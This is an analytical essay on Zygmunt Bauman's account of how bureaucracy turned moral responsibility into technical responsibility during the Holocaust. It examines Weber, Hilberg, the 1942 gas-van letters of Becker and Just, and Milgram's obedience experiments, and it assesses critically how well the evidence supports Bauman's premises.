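# Bauman on technical and moral responsibility in bureaucratic killing

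## What was Bauman trying to explain?

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman set out to explain how a modern European state got large numbers of ordinary people to take part in the murder of the Jews. Much of his answer concerns how bureaucracies work. They divide a large undertaking into small tasks, and the people who do these tasks come to answer for doing them correctly and no longer for what the tasks do to other people. Bauman called the first kind of responsibility technical and the second moral.

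Between 1941 and 1945 Nazi Germany, with allied governments and local helpers, killed about six million Jews. The persecution had begun in 1933 with laws that pushed German Jews out of public employment. After invading Poland in 1939, the Germans forced Jews into ghettos, closed and overcrowded city districts where hunger and disease killed many. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units of the SS (the Nazi party's armed and police organisation), began mass shootings, marching Jews to ditches and killing them at close range. The SS then turned to gas, first in sealed vans and later in chambers at camps in occupied Poland, to which trains brought Jews from much of Europe. *Zygmunt Bauman's Window*, by the literary scholar Bryan Cheyette (2019), puts the Jewish population of Poland at 3.5 million in 1939 and 250,000 after the war, most of them then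 in the Soviet Union.

### Bauman and the origin of the book

Bauman was born in Poznań in 1925 to a poor Jewish family. He fled east with his parents on one of the last trains in September 1939, finished school in the Soviet Union and at eighteen joined the Polish army that fought beside the Soviets. In *Through the Window Again*, their introduction to a volume of essays on the book, Palmer and Brzeziński quote his memory of entering Lublin with his battery and seeing the Majdanek camp, where corpses still lay in heaps. By the end of the war he was a convinced communist. He served in the new regime's Internal Security Corps and had risen to major when the army dismissed him in an anti-Jewish purge in 1953. He then taught sociology at the University of Warsaw until the antisemitic campaign of 1968 drove him from the country. After a short period in Israel, he moved to the University of Leeds,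 in England, where he settled. He died in Leeds in 2017.

Cheyette emphasizes this history. Bauman had held some power in a state that was remaking its society, and had told his wife that a revolution could not avoid hurting some innocent people, so he knew the official's side as well as the victim's. That may explain why he wrote about officials as he did, but it isn't evidence that he was right about them.

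Bauman wrote nothing about the Holocaust for a long time. According to *Bauman on the Holocaust* (2021), his sociological work in Poland up to 1968 never dealt with genocide or the Nazi period. A memoir by his wife, Janina, changed this. She had survived the Warsaw Ghetto as a girl, and then a time in hiding, but for some four decades she did not tell her husband or daughters the full story. She published it in 1986 as *Winter in the Morning*. In the preface, quoted in *The Warsaw experience of Janina Bauman* (2021), she wrote that cruelty dehumanises its victims before it destroys them, and her husband later gave dehumanisation a large place in his own account. He told an interviewer that when he read the memoir, he realised he "had absolutely no understanding about this event". In the preface to his own book, he wrote that the Holocaust had until then seemed to him like a framed picture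 on a wall, quite distinct from the rest of the furnishings. He now thought of it as a window onto things about modern society that were otherwise invisible.

### The puzzle of the normal perpetrator

Bauman complained that scholars treated the Holocaust either as an event in Jewish history, the worst outbreak of an old European antisemitism, or as one of history's many massacres, further proof of human savagery. Neither view led them to revise the theory of modern society. His fellow sociologists commonly held that civilisation tames violent impulses and that society gives people their moral restraints, which implies that mass murder must be a breakdown of society. But the German state that carried out the Holocaust had working ministries, railways and courts.

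Bauman also drew on Nechama Tec's study of people who rescued Jews. Tec looked for links between readiness to help and class, education, religious denomination or politics, and found none. Bauman concluded that moral behaviour has no social determinants, but the absence of these correlations in one study does not establish such a broad claim. Tec's result still counts against the simpler view that people behave decently because of what they learned from their position in society.

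Bauman thought historical research had all but ruled out the easiest explanation of the killers, that they were sadists or madmen. He relied on George Kren and Leon Rappoport, who wrote that no more than a tenth of the SS were abnormal by conventional clinical criteria. Survivors of most camps remembered one guard, or at most a few, for outbursts of sadistic cruelty, while the prisoners found the other guards' behaviour at least comprehensible. Kren and Rappoport added that the great majority of SS men would have passed the psychiatric tests given to American army recruits. These were only judgements, but even if the true share of abnormal men were two or three times their figure, most of the perpetrators would still need explaining.

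Normal perpetrators are puzzling because normal people generally recoil from hurting others. The political theorist Hannah Arendt reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer who organised deportations. She wrote that the planners of the killing had to overcome "the animal pity by which all normal men are affected" when they see physical suffering. Bauman adopted both the phrase and the problem. He pointed out that the SS leadership also seems to have seen this difficulty. It relied on routine and distrusted enthusiasm, so it tried to keep over-zealous men out of the killing units and punished killing for private motives, at least in principle. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, worried repeatedly about the sanity and morals of the men who did the work.

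However, Bauman offers no argument that the perpetrators had a nearly instinctive aversion to causing suffering; he wrote that we "can assume" it. If people easily lose that aversion towards those they have learned to hate or fear, hatred explains more of the killing and bureaucracy explains less. Several historians have made this argument against him.

### Hilberg's machinery and Weber's official

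Arendt's phrase applies to people who stand in front of the victim, and most participants never did. To account for them, Bauman turned to Raul Hilberg, whose *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) reconstructed the killing as an administrative process. Hilberg observed that most of those involved wrote memoranda, drew up plans, made telephone calls and went to meetings, and did not fire rifles or handle gas.

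Hilberg's larger thesis was that Germany could use its existing institutions, with the staff and habits they already had, and did not need a special kind. "The machinery of destruction," he wrote, "was the organized community in one of its special roles." A passage that Bauman quotes lists what each institution contributed: thorough planning from the civil service, discipline and callousness from the army, careful accounting and salvage from industry, and a sense of mission from the Nazi party. The personnel were equally unspecialised. Any member of the Order Police, the regular uniformed force, could be assigned to guard a ghetto or a deportation train, and the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the security police, presumed that any of its lawyers could lead a mobile killing unit. Since both the people and the organisations were ordinary, Bauman reasoned that the explanation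 must lie in something ordinary organisations do to the people in them.

Bauman took his account of such organisations from Max Weber (1864–1920), the German sociologist whose description of bureaucracy is still the standard one. Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that Weber's wife Marianne published the description after his death, in *Economy and Society*, and that it is an ideal type, a simplified model of a fully rational administration. Real offices match it more or less closely. Its core is a body of trained officials who work under rules and discipline. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber begins his list of features with fixed areas of jurisdiction, meaning that each office has its own kind of business, set by laws or regulations. The offices are ranked, with higher ones supervising lower ones, and Weber notes that a citizen can appeal from a lower office to the one above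 it. The officials work from written files and deal with cases by calculable rules and "without regard for persons".

Weber listed precision, speed and low cost among the advantages of bureaucracy. It also has a moral advantage, because an official who must act without regard for persons cannot favour his relatives. But the same rule also forbids him to act out of pity for the person whose case he is handling.

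The official in this model also has an ethic of his own. In his lecture *Politics as Vocation*, Weber (1919) said that the honour of the civil servant lies in his ability to carry out an order conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber expects an official who thinks an order wrong to object, but if his superior insists, he must carry it out and do it well. Weber called this moral discipline and self-denial in the highest sense. One respectable reason for the rule is that an elected government could hardly function if each official carried out only the policies he had voted for. Weber assigned responsibility to the political leader, who bears it personally and may not pass it on.

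Bauman read the passage less kindly: "Through honour, discipline is substituted for moral responsibility." His example is Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the Einsatzgruppen and stood trial at Nuremberg. Ohlendorf claimed to have disapproved of what his unit did. When the court asked why he had not resigned, he replied that if he had exposed the unit's deeds to get his release, he would have let his men be wrongly accused. He also said he was in no position to judge whether his orders were moral, because he was a soldier and a cog in a great machine. Ohlendorf was on trial for his life and had an obvious motive to talk like Weber's official, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he thought in 1941, though it is better evidence that he expected the excuse to sound honourable.

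Scholars already disagreed about whether any of this could be blamed on Weber. At a symposium in 1978, the theologian Richard Rubenstein argued that nothing in Weber's account of modern administration ruled out what the Nazis did. Guenther Roth, a leading Weber scholar, said he could not accept a single sentence of this and reminded the audience that Weber had been a liberal. Bauman rightly thought that Roth's reply missed the point, because Rubenstein was making a claim about Weber's model, and Weber's own politics are not part of it.

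### Instrumental rationality and the road to extermination

The model has no such barrier because it describes instrumental rationality, which means choosing the most efficient means to an end without judging the end. An office that works this way can reject a method as too slow or too expensive, but it has no step for judging whether the purpose is wicked.

Bauman illustrated this with what the historian Karl Schleunes had called the twisted road to Auschwitz. On this account, Hitler set the aim of a territory without Jews but did not specify how to achieve it. Officials first tried emigration, and Eichmann made his name by speeding it up in annexed Austria. After the conquest of Poland they planned a Jewish reservation around Nisko, but the German administrators of occupied Poland objected that they already had enough Jews to police. Eichmann then spent a year on a scheme to ship the Jews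 to Madagascar, which failed because of the distance, the shortage of ships and the British navy. Meanwhile, each conquest brought more Jews under German rule. In October 1941 Himmler stopped Jewish emigration, and physical extermination became the chosen method. Bauman argued that officials arrived at each method, from emigration to extermination, by asking what was feasible and what it would cost.

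The account comes from the "functionalist" historians, who held that the policy emerged piecemeal from the workings of the regime. Their "intentionalist" opponents thought Hitler had meant to murder the Jews from early on. Bauman sided firmly with the functionalists, so any doubts about their account also apply to his argument.

### The rest of the argument

Bureaucracy is only one part of Bauman's explanation, although it is the part that most readers remember. Officials who will carry out any purpose still need to be given one. Bauman argued that this purpose came from what he called the gardening state, an idea he credited to the philosopher Ernest Gellner. A modern government of this kind has a design for society, as a gardener has for a plot. It cultivates the people who fit the design and regards the others as weeds. Modern racism then defined the weeds on grounds that no conversion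 or schooling could alter, which left removal as the only remedy.

Such a design also needs a society too weak to resist it. In a sentence Palmer and Brzeziński quote, Bauman says that the design makes genocide legitimate, the bureaucracy is its vehicle, and the paralysis of society gives it the "road clear" sign. He had in mind periods of deep dislocation, when the groups and institutions that normally oppose a government have lost their strength. He therefore thought competing centres of power were the best protection against another genocide. Palmer and Brzeziński concede that this part of the book is thin. Bauman says little about the interwar crises or fascism.

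Bauman complained when critics left the design out. Replying to the historian Ian Kershaw, he said that modern technology and management had enabled the Holocaust and that he "never suggested that they were the causes". The book mostly supports this. In it, Bauman calls modern civilisation a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust, and says that bureaucracy need not lead to such things. But he also writes that the idea of the Final Solution was "an outcome of the bureaucratic culture", and that the choice of extermination came out of routine bureaucratic procedures. Those sentences make bureaucracy a cause, so Kershaw's reading is understandable. The claim that bureaucracy made it easy for normal people to take part in a murder others had decided on is different from the claim that bureaucracy produced the decision. Evidence about how clerks and policemen behaved once they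 had their orders bears only on the first claim.

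## How does a bureaucracy turn moral responsibility into technical responsibility?

Bauman assumed that normal people recoil from hurting others, so a bureaucracy that gets them to help with a murder has to deal with that reaction. His introductory chapter distinguishes two ways this happened. Some participants, mainly those near the killing, such as Ohlendorf and his men, felt the reaction and learned to act against it. Bauman called this the social production of moral indifference. Far more participants had nothing to overcome, because they never saw the harm while they worked. He called this the social production of moral invisibility and thought it more sinister, since it could draw in many people who would never face a hard choice.

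Bauman's example of moral invisibility is an arms factory. The workers rejoice when a large order saves their jobs, and they also sincerely lament the massacres that Ethiopians and Eritreans inflict on each other. They needn't be hypocrites, because nothing in an ordinary working day makes them connect the order with the massacres.

Bauman took his conditions for moral indifference from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman. Kelman argued that three conditions, singly or together, wear away inhibitions against atrocity: someone with legal authority orders the violence, rules and fixed roles make it routine, and ideology dehumanises the victims. Bauman remarked that authorisation and routine sound familiar because they are the ordinary principles of any well-run office. Routine also helps to explain moral invisibility, since someone following a procedure has no particular moment at which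 they must decide whether to begin.

The fourth and sixth chapters of the book describe the mechanism in more detail. Bauman doesn't number its steps, but there are five.

### Rank and specialisation

The process begins with a hierarchical division of labour, in which one person gives an order and another carries it out, often with several grades between them. Bauman contrasted this with a craftsman's workshop, where the master does the same work as his apprentice, only better. The head of a modern department was usually trained differently from his subordinates and may never have done their job. He learns the results from reports, as figures or charts, and he can give a competent order without being able to picture its consequences.

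The philosopher John Lachs had already described such an arrangement as the mediation of action, in which someone else performs my action for me and so "stands between me and my action". The person who wanted the deed done never experiences it and does not consider it his own, while the person who does it attributes it to whoever gave the order and sees himself as a blameless instrument. Lachs also held that knowing abstractly that something is evil does not reliably guide people or motivate them enough. He thought that even the best people are in a moral vacuum without first-hand acquaintance with their actions.

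In the passages Bauman quotes, Lachs was thinking largely of harms that nobody intends. He wrote that often no person or group had planned or caused the whole harm. That describes a famine caused by a fall in commodity prices better than the Holocaust, which had planners. Lachs's account of the intermediary still applies to the officials who worked under those planners.

Rank alone does not guarantee obedience, however. A subordinate who answers only to his superior still knows, at least in theory, what his work leads to, so he can weigh his superior's approval against the repulsiveness of the result and refuse the order. Bauman imagined a functionary who accepts an order to shoot soldiers but decides that no superior may order him to shoot babies.

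Specialisation makes it much harder for people to compare their own task with its final result. Bauman contrasted two men in a war, one who orders a crew to load bombs onto an aircraft and one who keeps a bomb factory supplied with steel. The first may have no vivid picture of the devastation, but he knows what bombs do. The second need not think about bombing at all, and his days would be much the same if the factory made boilers. Bauman called such work "multifinal", meaning it can form part of many different undertakings and other people decide which. He quoted Kren and Rappoport, who asked whether workers in the chemical plants that made napalm would accept responsibility for burned babies, or even realise that others might reasonably hold them responsible. Bauman was sure they would not.

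Bauman followed Hilberg in arguing that whatever the Jewish councils did to keep a ghetto alive also served a German purpose. A council that allocated rooms and rations efficiently, or that refused bribes, made the ghetto easier to run for the people who meant to empty it. But the councils worked under extreme coercion, and a council member could know very well whom he was helping. Their work is therefore an example of one task serving two opposed ends, rather than evidence of moral blindness.

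The steel manager is also less blind than the word "invisibility" implies. Bauman gave three reasons why officials did not see where their work led: the causal links were hard to spot, people naturally avoid worrying more than they must, and the moral character of the work was sometimes purposely concealed. An official who can't trace the links, or whose superiors have lied to him, doesn't face a moral question. But an official who avoids tracing them presumably suspects that he would dislike what he found, so the question has come up for him, if only briefly, and he has put it aside. Much of the force of Bauman's claim depends on how many officials were ignorant and how many avoided finding out, and his argument about the structure of offices can't settle that.

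### Good work as a moral achievement

An official who does not consider the final result of the process still needs a way to judge his work. His profession and his superior expect him to use the best available methods, follow the rules and not waste money. Once he is responsible only for meeting these standards, he has technical responsibility in Bauman's sense, and his task, once a means to something else, has become an end in itself.

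Bauman did not think that such a person stops caring. He took from the economist Thorstein Veblen the idea of an instinct of workmanship, a desire to do well whatever one happens to be doing. Ambition, curiosity or fear of a superior may strengthen it, but Bauman thought that workmanship would generally be enough without them. In the sixth chapter, which interprets Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, he described technology as "moralized". The official's conscience remains active but turns from the people his work affects to the work itself. He feels pride in a job well done and shame at a poor one, and he speaks of duty, loyalty and discipline. (Whether that amounts to a loss of morality or to the adoption of a different one is a matter of dispute.)

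Bauman needs this step because distance explains only why people fail to object, not why they work hard, suggest improvements and solve problems nobody asked them to solve. Workmanship can explain all that without supposing that the officials hated anyone. But Bauman's claim that workmanship would be enough by itself is difficult to test, because an official in Nazi Germany who took pride in his work also had a career to think of, usually had some fear of his superiors, and had heard years of antisemitic propaganda.

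### People as quantities

Offices usually judge work by what they can measure, and this affects how their files describe the people affected by the work. Bauman's example is a railway manager who needs to describe his cargo only in tonnes per kilometre, whether the wagons hold people, sheep or barbed wire. Many other officials deal only with the cost, so both the input and the output of their work are money. Bauman counted this as dehumanisation, even though nobody has insulted or degraded anyone. It is hard even to formulate a moral judgement about a tonnage. He added that officials who think of people this way tend to see them as a nuisance when they resist, because resistance slows the work.

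The Nazis also dehumanised Jews by vilifying them, which Bauman treated separately. He used the sociologist Helen Fein's term "universe of obligation" for the circle of people who owe one another protection. Moral rules do not apply to people outside it. Bauman thought that, for Germans, expelling the Jews from the national community was enough to put them outside this circle. The expulsion began in 1933, when an official wrote a definition of "non-Aryan" into a civil service ordinance. To win the co-operation of other Europeans, the Nazis also compared Jews to lice, put up typhus warnings on ghetto walls and spoke of political hygiene.

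In *Genocidal Dehumanisation as a Discursive Strategy in the Modern Era*, Savage (2009) distinguishes between describing victims as disease, as animals or subhumans, and as the impersonal units of bureaucratic language. All three make killing seem legitimate. The language of disease always gives people a motive to kill as well, and the language of animals sometimes does, but bureaucratic language never does. If Savage is right, quantifying victims can help an official carry on with a murder but can't explain why anyone wanted it, which agrees with Bauman's insistence that the purpose had to come from outside the bureaucracy.

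Numbers do not necessarily make an official indifferent to the people they count, even if he has no other contact with them. Relief agencies count refugees and hospitals count deaths, often because someone cares about those people, and a large number may alarm an official. Quantification therefore produces indifference only together with the earlier steps, when the figure reaches someone whose task gives him no reason to ask what it stands for.

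### Responsibility that rests on nobody

In the last step, members of the organisation come to believe that someone else must answer for the result. A superior tells his subordinates that he alone is responsible for what they do on his orders, and Bauman thought this reassurance offset the discomfort of obeying. But the superior has orders of his own. Responsibility can also pass between departments, since an official whose department only compiles lists can say that another department decides what to do with them. Bauman called the result free-floating responsibility. Each member sincerely believes that he was at someone else's disposal, and the person he holds responsible would name someone else in turn.

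Bauman claimed that this reasoning operates before a crime, although lawyers and historians usually encounter it afterwards, as an excuse. In his account, people who would never break ordinary moral rules on their own will take part in a crime because they are already sure that some proper authority is responsible for it. In a later book, he wrote of "guilt without culprits", in a passage that Andersson and Anechiarico quote in their work on conflicts of interest in government.

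Hierarchy alone would not make responsibility float. In Weber's model, the political leader is ultimately responsible, so a subordinate who says a superior is responsible can name that person. Responsibility floats only when nobody can say who made the decision, which is likely when work is specialised or when a leader sets an aim and leaves the methods open. Even then, only the participants' belief about who is responsible is unsettled. Ohlendorf surrendered his conscience to his superiors, but it doesn't follow that they had relieved him of any responsibility.

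### The gas-van correspondence

Several of these steps appear in letters that officials wrote about the gas vans in the spring and summer of 1942. These were trucks whose engine exhaust filled a sealed compartment and killed the people locked inside. The historian Christopher Browning traced their history in *Fateful Months* (1985), drawing partly on the records of West German trials. Hilberg reviewed the book in *A Note on the Genesis of the Final Solution* and noted how many people were involved. The mayor of Belgrade billed the SS for food supplied to the Jews in the Semlin camp, and the gas van later drove through the city with the people inside pounding on the door.

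The job of designing the vans passed down through the ranks. Holocaust Controversies (2011), a blog that answers Holocaust deniers, traces it from Walter Rauff, who headed the technical office of the Reich Security Main Office, to Friedrich Pradel, the chief of the motor pool, and then to the chief mechanic, Harry Wentritt. Rauff mentioned that a "more humane method of execution" was needed in the East. Wentritt later testified how his workshop had connected the exhaust to the compartment. Rauff himself cited an order from above. In a letter of March 1942, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Gassing Victims*, he wrote that the vans were operating "pursuant to the order" of the Chief of the Security Police, Reinhard Heydrich.

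August Becker, an SS chemist, inspected the vans and reported to Rauff from Kiev on 16 May. Most of his letter, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *SS Untersturmführer Dr. August Becker to SS-Obersturmbannführer Walter Rauff*, is about vehicle maintenance. The large vans, built by Saurer, skidded after half an hour of rain and could not reach execution sites ten to fifteen kilometres from the main roads. Brake parts had broken, and Becker had obtained replacements by persuasion and bribery. He had ordered small leaks soldered on the spot because sending the vans to Berlin would use too much fuel. He had also fitted some vans with shutters to make them look like house trailers, but civilians already called them death vans.

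The people Becker showed concern for in this letter were German. Several commanders made their own men unload the bodies, because prisoners given the job might try to escape. The men complained of headaches, and Becker warned of "immense psychological injuries" and asked for orders to protect them. He called the victims "persons to be executed" and treated them as a difficulty when they realised what was about to happen and became restless. He complained that drivers in a hurry were suffocating people who were meant to die by "dozing off", and claimed that under his instructions they now fell asleep peacefully. The educational website Holocaust Denial on Trial points out that he wrote openly of places of execution and the application of gas.

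The file containing Becker's letter became evidence at Nuremberg. The Nuremberg Trials Project lists other messages in the file, written in June by Rauff and three other officials. One of these officials, Trühe, asked for another van because a transport of Jews arrived every week and three vans were not enough. He also asked for twenty new gas hoses because the old ones leaked.

Willy Just, a workshop foreman in the motor pool, wrote to Rauff about technical changes on 5 June. He began by reporting that since December "ninety-seven thousand have been processed, using three vans", without any defects in the vehicles, according to the English version in PHDN's *Rauff Letter*. Another translation, hosted by UC San Diego, gives the German verb as a form of *verarbeiten*, the normal word for processing a raw material. Just treated an explosion at Kulmhof, the German name for the killing site at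 Chelmno in occupied Poland, as an isolated case caused by improper operation.

He then went through seven possible improvements, including a drain, a rustproof pipe and a sliding grid for faster unloading. He gave most attention to the size of the compartment. The Saurer vans handled badly off the road when full, but carrying fewer people made the operation take longer, because the gas had more empty space to fill. He therefore wanted a shorter compartment, fully occupied. The manufacturer had objected that this would overload the front axle, but Just replied that the weight balanced itself, because the load moved towards the rear doors during the operation.

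In his note, Just calls the victims "subjects treated", "the load" and "the cargo", and refers to what their bodies discharged as liquids and dirt. Holocaust Controversies' *Rebuttal of Alvarez on Gas Vans* (2016) observes that he never explicitly named the purpose of the vehicles. But he could not keep up this vocabulary in the paragraph on lighting. The crews hardly ever used the lamps and had suggested removing them. Just advised against it, because when the doors closed and the compartment went dark, the load rushed towards the remaining light and made the doors hard to lock. He connected the noise at this moment with "the fear aroused by the darkness", so he knew that he was writing about terrified people, and he concluded that the lamps should stay on for the first few minutes.

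This paragraph also casts doubt on Becker's report of peaceful deaths, which he wrote less than three weeks earlier to the superior who would judge his work.

### What Bauman made of the vans

In his introductory chapter, Bauman placed the gas vans in a series of inventions that put the victims out of the killers' sight. The administrators of the killing had found close-range shootings inefficient and bad for morale. At the fixed gas chambers, the last in the series, the killer only had to empty a sack of chemicals through an opening in the roof. Becker's letter supports this account of the motive but shows that the vans served it badly. Men who had not shot anyone now had to pull the bodies out, and Becker feared for their sanity. Bauman gets some better evidence from Just, who proposed leaving out the observation windows, which the crews hardly ever used, although his reason was that the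 vans would take less time to build.

In the last chapter, Bauman quoted Browning's summary of Just's note and argued that Just was writing in the ordinary language of a truck expert, who deals with loads and fluids, rather than using euphemisms. Browning had concluded that the motor-pool staff were troubled mainly by complaints about their product, because its faults reflected on their workmanship. That conclusion matches Bauman's third step almost exactly.

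Bauman was partly right about the language. Both letters were top secret, and Becker wrote plainly of executions in his, so secrecy alone can't explain why Just did not. "Load" and "cargo" are what a truck mechanic would say. "Processed" looks much more like a euphemism for "killed", since mechanics do not process what a truck carries.

The more serious difficulty is that neither man's task was multifinal. A steel supplier may not know what the steel is for, but nobody could improve the drainage of a gas van without knowing why it needed draining. The letters therefore show men applying technical standards and quantification while knowing exactly what they were helping to do. In Bauman's terms, they are evidence of moral indifference and hardly bear on moral invisibility. The manufacturer's staff, who raised the point about the axle, would be a better test of moral invisibility, but what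 they knew is unclear from Just's note.

The lack of moral language in a memorandum about vehicle repairs doesn't prove that its writer had no moral thoughts, because such a note would normally discuss only the repairs. The trial records that Browning used have a different weakness, because a mechanic under investigation for murder had a strong motive to say that he had been thinking about the truck.

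### The argument in premises

Bauman never set out his argument formally. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

1. In an organisation with several ranks, most of the people who give or relay orders do not witness what the orders do to anyone. (Empirical)
2. When the organisation also divides its work by speciality, most members can do their tasks properly without considering what purpose the tasks serve. (Empirical)
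3. A task can meet every technical standard whatever its purpose. (Conceptual: this follows from what a technical standard is)
4. Members want to do their work well, and this desire absorbs the moral concern that they would otherwise have for the people affected. (Empirical)
5. Members who know those people only as quantities are less likely to ask what they owe them. (Empirical)
6. Members generally believe that someone else answers for the result. (Empirical)
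7. The aversion to harming others restrains people only weakly unless they perceive the harm and see it as their own doing. (Empirical)
8. Therefore most members of such an organisation will do their part in whatever it undertakes, murder included, without having to desire the result. (Conclusion)

The conclusion also requires that no outside force, such as a court, a church or a hostile public, stops the officials. Bauman addressed that condition separately, in his account of a society too weak to resist.

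Premises 1 and 2 are plausible descriptions of large organisations, and premise 3 is hard to deny. Premise 4 is more doubtful. Even if an official can do his job without thinking about the victims, it doesn't follow that doing it well stops him from thinking about them. People can take pride in their work and still worry about what it is for. Just's note does not settle the matter. He clearly thought about the people in the van enough to deal with the door lock, and he carried on. Perhaps he had learned in his workshop to see a frightened crowd as a lighting problem. But he may equally have cared nothing for Jews before he ever saw a gas van, in which case the bureaucracy merely made use of an indifference he already had.

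## Do experiments show that distance and divided tasks weaken restraint?

We cannot tell from Just's note whether his workshop made him indifferent, because nobody can observe what he would have done in a different post. Experimenters can get somewhat closer to an answer by taking people with no grudge against the victim, putting some of them nearer to the harm than others, and counting how many go through with it. Bauman devoted his sixth chapter to the best-known experiments of this kind, which the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University from August 1961 to May 1962.

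### Milgram's procedure and results

Milgram advertised for volunteers for a study of memory and learning. As he explains in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), each volunteer met an experimenter and an actor posing as another volunteer. The actor always became the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair, fixed an electrode to his wrist and seated the teacher at a generator with thirty switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and had to press the next switch up after every mistake. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock beforehand, which made the machine more convincing.

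In the usual version, the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, screamed at 285 and later fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him that the experiment required him to continue or that he had no other choice, but the experimenter never threatened him. Psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted expected about one person in a thousand to reach the last switch. In the first condition he published, in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 participants reached it.

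Milgram ran 23 conditions. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked his handwritten data sheets and analysed 21 of the conditions together. Five of these are directly relevant to Bauman's argument.

| Position of learner and teacher | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, not crying out | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, voice audible | 40 | 25 (62.5%) |
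| Learner in the same room | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Teacher only reads the words; another person gives the shocks | 40 | 37 (92.5%) |

### What Bauman inferred

Bauman treated the learner's four positions as a scale and concluded that cruelty becomes easier the more distant the victim is. In a passage quoted in Facing History's *A Matter of Obedience?*, he wrote that it is difficult to harm a person we touch and "quite easy to be cruel towards a person we neither see nor hear".

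The figures support only part of this scale. The number of participants who obeyed fell sharply, from 25 to 16, when the learner was in the same room. It fell by only four more when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand down. When the learner was in the next room, silencing him raised the number by one. With forty people in each condition, these last two differences could easily be due to chance. Bauman noticed how little difference the silence made and remarked that people seem to feel mostly through their eyes, which fits the figures better than his sentence about hearing.

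Even the silent learner could be heard pounding on the wall at 300 and 315 volts. Russell (2017), in *An Important Milgram-Holocaust Linkage*, used Milgram's papers to reconstruct earlier pilots without the pounding. In the first pilots, the teacher could see the learner through a translucent screen, and about 60 per cent went to the end. Milgram noticed that some of them looked away in order to keep going, so he replaced the screen with a solid wall. In a later pilot, the teacher could neither see nor hear the learner, and "virtually all" of the participants gave every shock. Milgram then added the pounding because he needed more disobedience to compare between conditions. The later pilot supports Bauman's claim about the unseen and unheard victim better than any of the official conditions, but "virtually all" is a summary from a trial run and is weaker evidence than a count.

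In another condition, Milgram paired friends or relatives, with the learner in the next room as usual, and 3 of 20 teachers continued to the highest shock. The sample was small, but knowing the learner seems to have mattered more than seeing him. This fits Bauman's argument about social distance quite well, since he thought the Nazis had put Jews outside the group of people to whom Germans felt obligations. It fits his account of offices less well, because an office can keep a victim out of sight without making him a stranger.

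Bauman also cited the condition in which someone else gave the shocks as evidence that splitting an action among several people makes each of them more willing to take part. The participant read out the word pairs, which was harmless in itself, while a second "teacher", who was working for Milgram, pressed the switches. The participant could hear the screams as well as in the standard version, so ignorance of the harm can't explain why only three people refused. Having someone else press the switches was apparently enough to make the rest willing to continue.

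Nick Haslam and his colleagues estimated the effect of this arrangement with a regression, which separates one feature's influence from that of others that varied with it. Their coefficient implies that the odds of going to the end were about nine times as high when another person gave the shocks. However, only one condition had this feature, and it also put an apparently willing colleague beside the participant. Another of Milgram's conditions helps partly separate the two influences. When two colleagues urged the participant on but he still pressed the switch himself, 29 of 40 went to the end. That is more than in the standard version but clearly fewer than the 37 who did so when someone else gave the shocks, so company alone probably doesn't account for the result. None of the ten social psychology textbooks that Nick Haslam's team surveyed mentioned the condition in which another person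 gave the shocks, though it is more relevant to office work than the famous conditions are.

Bauman also thought that people become accomplices through their own earlier acts. Each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the last, so a participant who stopped would have had to admit that the shock he had just given was already wrong. This is a plausible reading of the design, but Milgram never varied the size of the steps, so his data don't test it. The evidence is better for Bauman's view that disagreement among authorities revives conscience. When two experimenters gave conflicting directions, only 4 of 20 participants continued to the final shock.

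### Distance from the person in charge

Distance from the experimenter reduced obedience, whereas distance from the victim increased it. When the experimenter gave his instructions and then left, 9 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. When he left recorded instructions behind, 15 did. A large organisation usually separates its members from the head office as well as from the victims, so Milgram's results don't imply that every extra link in the chain of command makes obedience more likely. Bauman could answer that an office has a supervisor at each level who does the experimenter's job. In that case, obedience depends partly on close supervision, not only on the length of the chain.

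Milgram's participants also did little on their own initiative. In one condition, the teacher could choose any switch on each trial. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that the average shock was below 60 volts, less than the level at which the learner first showed discomfort. Only one participant in forty used the last switch. This counts against the idea that the laboratory released a general wish to hurt people. It also leaves a gap in Bauman's account, since he wanted to explain officials such as Just, who volunteered seven improvements that nobody had ordered.

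Bauman attributed such effort to workmanship, and Milgram had made a similar observation. His participants articulated the word pairs precisely and pressed the switches with great care, and he described people becoming absorbed in "the narrow technical aspects of the task". But he never compared a demanding task with an easy one, so nobody can tell from his data whether this care made people more obedient or whether tense people simply tried to do the job properly. Many were plainly still thinking about the learner. A social worker whom Milgram called Morris Braverman pressed the last switches while trying to hide uncontrollable laughter, and said afterwards that he had been most tense when he realised he was hurting someone.

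Another participant, Fred Prozi, asked at 180 volts who would take responsibility if anything happened to the man. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi went on. He asked again much later, got the same assurance and continued to 450 volts. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, also told the experimenter that she didn't want to be responsible, but she refused to go past 210 volts. Prozi's case resembles Bauman's free-floating responsibility, except that Prozi handed his responsibility to a particular man who stood in front of him and accepted it. In the organisation Bauman describes, each member would name somebody else.

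### People who relay orders and people who delegate

In *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles in the Milgram Obedience Paradigm* (1974), Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann placed students in Sydney in a chain of command. Some were transmitters, who passed on the experimenter's orders, and others were executants, who pressed the switch. Of the transmitters, 54 per cent continued to the end, compared with 28 per cent of the executants. Men obeyed more often than women in both roles (68 against 40 per cent as transmitters, 40 against 16 as executants), but obedience was higher among transmitters by a similar amount in both sexes. This is probably the most direct experimental support for Bauman's account of rank, because only the participant's place in the hierarchy changed. However, it is a single study of students, and nearly half of the transmitters refused.

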